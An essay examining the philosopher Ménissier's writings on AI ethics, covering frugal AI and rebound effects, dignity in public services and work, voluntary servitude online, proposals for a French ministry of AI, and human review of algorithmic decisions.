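In May 2024 Ménissier and the computer scientist Denis Trystram turned to a second case in an article for general readers in The Conversation France, where they asked whether AI can "really" be frugal. A month earlier Ménissier had given evidence to AFNOR, the French standards body, which was preparing a specification on the subject. According to the summary in *Quelle est la place de l'IA frugale ?* (Nicod, 2026), AFNOR calls AI frugal when people try to measure and reduce its environmental impact. It says they should avoid the superfluous, use fewer resources and consider the system's whole life cycle.

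Whether AI can "really" be frugal depends on what frugality means. In March 2024, Ménissier spoke to CIGREF's IT directors about "two versions of sobriety", one utilitarian and one aretaic. The utilitarian version presumably means getting the same results from fewer resources. The aretaic version would mean becoming people who want less, and so sometimes doing without AI.

The second version matters because of the rebound effect, in which efficiency gains raise demand and cancel some or all of the savings. If engineers halve the energy per request but people make 50% more requests, total energy use falls by only a quarter. If requests triple, it rises by half.

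Supercomputers have followed the second path. Trystram (2026) calculates in *IA générative, au delà de la fonctionnalité* that their performance has grown a billionfold in 40 years while their energy efficiency has improved less than seven-millionfold, so they use more power. By his figures, a leading machine drew up to 200 kilowatts in 1985, and one in 2024 drew 29 megawatts, roughly 150 times as much.

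Efficiency may not cause all of that growth. In *Au-delà de l’effet rebond*, Morand, Combaz and colleagues (2026) object that "rebound" suggests an unwanted side effect, when the companies concerned want demand to grow. Telecoms operators introduced 5G so that people would use more data. AI developers seek efficiency to train larger models, and Morand and colleagues find no sign that these developers aim to reduce consumption. Governments also encourage growth. In *L’IA générative (de l’entraînement à l’utilisation)*, Trystram (2024) described French strategy as spreading AI to every sector.

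Better chips and smaller models alone won't make AI frugal if the goal is growth. Prices could help. Pierre Delort argued in the business technology magazine Alliancy (2024) that companies paying per request have a reason to make fewer requests. But that reason weakens when efficiency lowers the price.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows total use rising fast. According to Trystram, data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and will use about twice as much by 2030, roughly what Japan uses. Nicod cites the International Energy Agency for the same doubling. Trystram counts 273 data centres in France, which use 2% of the country's electricity, and 35 more announced in 2025, three of them at a gigawatt each.

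How much of this is due to AI is less certain. Nicod puts AI's share of data-centre consumption at 50%, while Trystram calls it hard to estimate. The figures for single requests vary even more. Caillon and Allauzen, computer scientists at Université Paris Dauphine, cite an estimate of 4.32 grams of carbon dioxide for one answer from ChatGPT 3.5. *Derrière chaque réponse de l’IA, il y a de l’électricité* (Laurent, 2026) reports Google's own 2025 figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to Gemini. At the world's average carbon intensity, that is about 0.1 grams, some 40 times less than the ChatGPT estimate. The models, years and methods differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

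Counting single requests can also mislead. By Google's figure, a billion such requests a day would need a steady 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. Someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot a question is worrying about the wrong thing. The growth has to come from volume, training and heavier uses such as video, which depend mostly on what companies build and sell.

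Trystram lists the same four forms of reasoning as Ménissier, with a motto for each. His motto for consequentialism is to settle dilemmas by personal interest, which misstates Bentham and Mill, the utilitarians he names beside it, who counted everyone's interests. He doesn't apply the forms to energy one by one, but they could be applied to his proposal for a data centre run like an AMAP, a French scheme in which households share a farm's harvest. Users would accept a deliberately limited amount of computing and decide together how to divide it.

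A consequentialist would compare the value of each computation with its emissions. Under an ethics of duty, members would have to keep to the limit they had agreed, and someone who puts nature first would set that limit by what the planet can bear. An aretaist would ask members to want less. On this point, Ménissier and Trystram both draw on Ivan Illich, the critic of industrial society who wanted tools to serve people rather than specialists. Trystram concludes that we must sometimes suspend, degrade or give up a use of AI. Ménissier's slide on Illich pairs austerity with joy, so the virtue he has in mind is closer to knowing what is enough than to deprivation.

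### When the forms of reasoning disagree

Suppose a cancer researcher asks to exceed the shared data centre's limit. A consequentialist would approve because the likely benefit is large, but the members' agreement and the planetary limit both rule it out. Ménissier's scheme doesn't rank the four forms of ethics or explain how to weigh them against each other, so it can describe this disagreement but not resolve it.

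Ménissier came closest to an answer in 2019, when he observed that legal, social and ethical norms can diverge and treated the conflict as part of ethics rather than a fault in it. For him, a moral "ordeal" is a problem that makes people draw on resources they didn't know they had, and reasoning that spares them the ordeal isn't fully ethics. This is a plausible account of how a person matures, but it is less useful to a hospital that has to decide whether to fit an implant.

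In the webinar, Ménissier proposed more practical rules for co-design: there is no universal use for AI, all ethical assessment is culturally determined, and participants must show ethical and cultural tolerance. Tolerance keeps people talking, but it can't settle the cancer researcher's decision. Taken literally, the second rule also undermines the duties in his example, because patients are entitled to informed consent whatever their culture's view of it.

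Other respectable theories have the same gap. The British philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties and left people to weigh them by judgement, and doctors use the four principles of bioethics without a fixed ranking. Doctors manage because hospitals add procedures, such as ethics committees that have to decide and give reasons. Ménissier could do the same by naming who decides when a workshop ends in disagreement, and by requiring whoever decides to record which objection they overrode.

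In his June 2026 talk in Toulouse, Ménissier turned to the ethics of care, which starts from vulnerability and concern for others, and contrasted it with the Kantian and utilitarian focus on a rational, thinking subject. In the 2024 table, care had appeared alongside the principles of bioethics. In the talk, he also cited environmental philosophers who extend moral claims to all natural beings. Including more people and species in moral decisions helps with frugal AI, where most of the harm falls on those who never use the systems, but it also adds claims that somebody has to weigh.

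## Work, dignity and democratic control

In his October 2024 webinar, Ménissier proposed judging AI partly by how it affects people's dignity. He drew on the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who argued in *The Decent Society* (1996) that a society is decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. Margalit defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. A benefit claimant whom an office treats as a file number may have such a reason, even if she is so used to it that she no longer minds, but a minister whom a clerk forgets to greet does not.

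### From fair shares to dignity

In his slides, Ménissier raises two other questions before his own. He attributes the first to the American philosopher John Rawls: when can a distribution of goods be fair and acceptable to reasonable people? In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they didn't know whether they would turn out rich or poor, talented or not. He thought they would insist on equal basic liberties and accept inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off benefited.

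Margalit asks instead how institutions can avoid humiliating citizens. An institution can meet Rawls's standard of justice and still humiliate people. In Margalit's example, aid workers throw food to famine victims from a lorry, as if to dogs, even though everyone may get a fair share. Rawls saw part of the problem, since he counted the social bases of self-respect among the most important goods a society distributes. But his theory deals mainly with what people receive, while Margalit cares about how institutions treat them when distributing it.

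Ménissier then asks how to develop AI systems that are efficient, reliable and useful without harming the people who use them or are subject to them, or degrading those people's "social and human dignity". It is important that he includes people who are subject to a system, because they are seldom the ones who buy it. For example, a hospital buys diagnostic software and a doctor uses it, but the result affects the patient.

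His wording moves from institutions to systems, which wrongly implies that developers can build dignity into a system. France's family benefits offices, for example, score recipients by their risk of overpayment to decide whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions and reported in November 2023 that low income and unemployment raised the score. The score may well predict overpayments, since people with unstable incomes have more changes to declare and more chances to make a mistake. But they would still have good reason to feel humiliated if an official went through their bank statements because they were poor.

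An office could use much the same data to find people who are missing out on benefits and pay them automatically. Agnoux, Theuret and colleagues (2025), in *Le service public à l’épreuve de l’intelligence artificielle*, call this "proactive administration". It would spare people the forms and the queue, and the model might be nearly identical to the one that looks for overpayments. Agnoux and colleagues also cite a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 80% of respondents preferred access to a human, even if only during opening hours, to an AI messaging service at any hour. Some of them would no doubt use the chatbot outside those hours, but an office that closes its counter to save money can't assume nobody will miss it.

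### Dignity at work

Ménissier applied these concerns to work before ChatGPT's release. In October 2021 he joined a round table on AI and recruitment in Lyon, organised by the state employment service and a digital business association, and spoke about what ethics AI needs in human resources.

Recruitment is a good test of his questions. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". That is an unfair way to distribute jobs, and fair distribution is Rawls's subject. Even if engineers remove the bias, applicants may still talk to a camera, receive an automatic rejection and never learn whether a person looked at their file. It is less obvious that this is humiliating, because many human recruiters don't reply at all. Applicants have a stronger complaint if the software has made a mistake and nobody at the company will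 look again.

His later talks moved from hiring to the work itself. In January 2024, according to his activity report, Ménissier gave a lecture at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (CNAM) in Paris on how to "œuvrer" in a decent society. The verb is related to *œuvre*, the word French translators of Hannah Arendt use for making lasting things, as opposed to the labour people must repeat to live. It can also just mean working towards something, so Ménissier may not have had Arendt's distinction in mind. But the distinction is useful for thinking about AI, because a translator who spends her days correcting machine output may keep her salary and lose the sense that the text is hers.

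Two of his hosts in 2024 had a direct interest in working conditions. His March podcasts for INTEFP, which trains France's labour inspectors, were titled "Work in motion". In December he spoke at a webinar run by ANACT, the national agency for improving working conditions, and the International Labour Organization. The organisers asked whether generative AI at work was moving from wild practices to domesticated uses. His subject was the ethical and political stakes of "algorithmising" professional activities. Unlike the CNAM lecture and the podcasts, this talk has no text or recording linked in the activity report, so this description relies on its title alone.

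The question of who domesticates AI is political. An employer can ban chatbots, buy one and make everyone use it, or work out the rules with staff. French law gives employees some say: a company with at least 50 of them must consult its elected works council before introducing new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had begun piloting before the consultation was over. In the government file *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle also promises to involve workers and unions in drawing up AI regulation. However, a works council has no veto and can delay a tool more easily than stop it.

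The pressure on workers is growing because AI can do more of the work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, reached 41.3% on the same measure, about sixteen times as much in just over a year. It reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

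The index covers projects that a freelancer can finish remotely and hand over, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that 41.3% of jobs will go. It leaves out nurses, receptionists and others who have to be present to do their work. Clients also still have to judge the result. But if the price of such projects collapses, many freelancers will lose income long before AI can do all of them. Rawls's question then becomes who shares in the savings. Margalit's test requires more than compensation, because he thought a decent society should give everyone the chance of a reasonably meaningful occupation, paid or not. Ménissier asks about harm to those who use a system or are subject to it, which doesn't clearly cover an illustrator who has lost her clients to a system she never used.

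### Is convenience a form of servitude?

Most people use AI without an employer or a public office making them. Ménissier explained the risk in this through La Boétie's idea of voluntary servitude. La Boétie argued that a tyrant is only one man, and that the rest of his power comes from the people who obey him, inform for him and collect his taxes. They could bring him down without a fight if they stopped serving him, and La Boétie was puzzled that they keep doing it.

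In *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, Ménissier (2021) draws five causes from him. People get used to domination. They are isolated and lose the habit of criticism. Entertainment softens them, and they believe the flattering stories a tyrant spreads about himself. Finally, a chain of smaller tyrants runs down through society, who each profit from being close to power.

Ménissier thinks this diagnosis can help explain life online. Platforms try to maximize each user's attention and comfort, so they filter out whatever might clash with the user's opinions. Ménissier calls the result a kind of digital opium, and fears the conformism that Alexis de Tocqueville saw as a danger to democracy. Users also know little about how their tools work or what harm they do to society and the environment. They feel more powerful while becoming more dependent, and their desire for freedom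 can lead them to accept losing it. He presents all this as hypotheses to study.

Ménissier's point about comfortable opinions has not held up very well. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that people did see a great deal of content from like-minded sources, as Ménissier would expect. But reducing that content by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on the political attitudes of some 23,000 users.

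There is better evidence that people go along with things they would rather not have. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), asked American students how much money they would want in return for giving up TikTok. On average they wanted $59 to leave if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. By staying, each student gives the others a reason to stay, which is close to La Boétie's picture of subjects who sustain the power over them.

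Dependence on a convenient service begins to resemble La Boétie's voluntary servitude when leaving is hard and the supplier can change the terms at will. Someone who follows a navigation app saves time and can buy a map tomorrow. La Boétie's subjects lost their property, their children and sometimes their lives, so dependence alone doesn't justify the comparison. A delivery rider whose app sets his pay meets both conditions, but he needs the money, so "voluntary" is the wrong word for him. The benefit claimant with a risk score never chose at all. Voluntary servitude best describes cases between the navigation app and these two, such as a social network that people dislike but would lose too much by leaving on their own.

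Ménissier's argument is also hard to refute, because both complaints about a platform and contentment with it would count as evidence that it oppresses people. To make the argument testable, he would have to say when people are freely choosing a convenient service. A plausible test is whether they would still accept the service if they understood how it worked and had a real alternative.

### A ministry of AI

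La Boétie's remedy depends on many people withdrawing their support together. One student who deletes TikTok changes very little, but a government can act for everyone at once. In *Pour un ministère de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in *Libération* on 7 August 2024, Ménissier and Bertolucci (2024) called on the next government to create a ministry for AI. The timing was good because July's elections had left no majority and the outgoing ministers were only handling day-to-day business. They filed the article under public ethics, government action and reform of the state, which suggests they saw AI as a problem for how the state works as well as for industry.

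A full minister has her own department and can argue with other ministers as an equal, which matters for a technology that affects schools, courts, hospitals and employment at once. In a written question to the government, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, the centrist MP Philippe Latombe noted that many experts had already been asking for a full digital ministry on these grounds.

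The government that took office on 21 September 2024 included Clara Chappaz as secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, under the minister for higher education and research. Secretary of state is the lowest ministerial rank. There is no evidence that the *Libération* article influenced the creation of her post, and the government had another possible reason, since it was preparing an international AI summit in Paris. In October, Latombe complained that the post came last in the order of protocol and that placing it under higher education drastically narrowed its scope. He also objected that AI is only one part of digital policy and that naming it first might draw attention away from cybersecurity and sovereignty, an objection that would also apply to a ministry of AI.

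The government answered him in March 2025. By then, a new prime minister had promoted Chappaz to minister delegate and moved her to the economy ministry. The government said the move kept digital policy consistent with economic policy, while other ministries contributed their own expertise. A week later, she set out the government's priorities to MPs. The Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025), lists attracting data centres, training 100,000 people for AI jobs by 2030 and spreading AI through public administration. She promised an AI tool for every public official and a plan for every ministry. She also said she would make sure France applied the European AI regulation in a way that favoured innovation.

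In October 2025 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu appointed Naïma Moutchou full minister for AI, the civil service and digital affairs, but Lecornu resigned the next morning. His second government, formed a week later, returned AI to a minister delegate at the economy ministry, Anne Le Hénanff, under Roland Lescure. Neither she nor Chappaz got the separate ministry that Ménissier and Bertolucci had asked for. When the MP Erwan Balanant later asked the economy ministry about economic policy, the government treated AI in its reply as a reason to invest in companies, data centres and electricity, and as a way to make public services more efficient.

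Chappaz's hearing also shows the best reason to put oversight elsewhere, which is that a minister who wants AI in every office is badly placed to say that an office shouldn't have it. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, is independent of ministers and can fine both companies and public bodies. Existing regulators also know their fields, so a medicines agency will spot a dangerous diagnostic tool sooner than a new ministry would. In September 2025 the government proposed enforcing the European regulation this way, with the consumer protection directorate coordinating and bodies such as the CNIL and the media regulator supervising their own areas.

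When several regulators share oversight, someone who loses a job through a faulty system might have to approach the CNIL, the labour inspectorate and the anti-discrimination ombudsman, and each could send her to the next. Small regulators also compete for the same few engineers. The government has responded to this shortage with a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which pools the expertise of existing bodies and can test systems but not ban them. The Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle calls the institute a first in Europe, although Britain had set one up in 2023.

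Agnoux and colleagues leave open whether to create a new agency or widen the powers of existing ones. The report's two coordinators, who made the proposals in their own names, also want an independent observatory to list and audit the AI that public bodies use. They would model it on OBVIA, the Quebec observatory for which Ménissier co-wrote a white paper. Bertolucci's contribution to the report doesn't commit him to these proposals.

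A ministry and independent regulators are compatible, since the ministry can set policy while the regulators enforce the law. For someone harmed by a bad decision, the minister's rank matters less than whether anyone outside the government can switch the system off. In *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), parliament's science and technology office, OPECST, wrote that AI was becoming increasingly political and called for democratic control. Neither a ministry nor a regulator provides that control unless parliament and the public can see what it is doing.

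### Public officials and the call to civilise

Ménissier gave his talk to managers in Brest three days after Chappaz's appointment. The following week he spoke online to a conference of social workers. In November 2024 he gave evidence at a mock trial of AI, which a public innovation laboratory staged in Grenoble with the local authorities.

One risk for such audiences appears in his October webinar, where he discussed Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil" alongside a 2023 article by Noam Chomsky and colleagues that applied it to ChatGPT. Arendt used the phrase for Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews and presented himself as a man doing his job. Chomsky and his co-authors thought ChatGPT was making a similar excuse when it declined to take a moral position and referred to its creators. The comparison is far-fetched for a chatbot, but an official who tells a claimant that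 the software decided is making this kind of excuse.

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the decision. Agnoux and Theuret want a competent official to approve any individual decision based on an algorithm before it takes effect. Experience in Poland suggests this isn't enough. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may sometimes have been right, but few systems are right that often about people's lives. Officials also need time to read the file and managers who don't punish them for disagreeing, or their approval is only a formality.

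On his last slide in the webinar, Ménissier calls on his audience to "civilise the algorithmic society", a phrase close to the title of his contribution at the Strasbourg bioethics forum eight months earlier. Margalit used the related word "civilised" for a society whose members do not humiliate one another, and "decent" for one whose institutions do not humiliate people. If Ménissier follows him, civilising means changing how people behave, for instance how they treat each other online. But his concern with public services and work involves institutions, so he probably means both. The difference affects what his listeners should do, because the managers in Brest could teach their staff good manners and still run an office whose rules humiliate people by leaving nobody able to correct a mistake.

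He was due to take the question further in the Sorbonne webinar of June 2026, on what AI lacks in order to be political. No public recording, summary or report confirms that the session took place, so only the title is available. The organisers, Gefen and Tallent, wrote in the programme that a language model extracts general statistical truths from messy data, while a democracy turns scattered preferences into legitimate decisions. They warned that treating the two as alike would reduce democracy to optimisation, and preferred tools that assist collective deliberation without replacing it.

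AI can already assist in this way. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had an AI system draft statements for small groups in Britain who disagreed about public issues. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. AI has the skill to word a compromise, but to be political it would also need a stake in the decision and would have to be something that the people who lose from the decision could vote out.

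AI could still be useful in an assembly such as the Grenoble area's citizens' convention on climate, which Ménissier lists among his activities from 2022 to 2024. Members could ask a model to summarise the evidence or draft a compromise, then argue over the draft and vote on it themselves.
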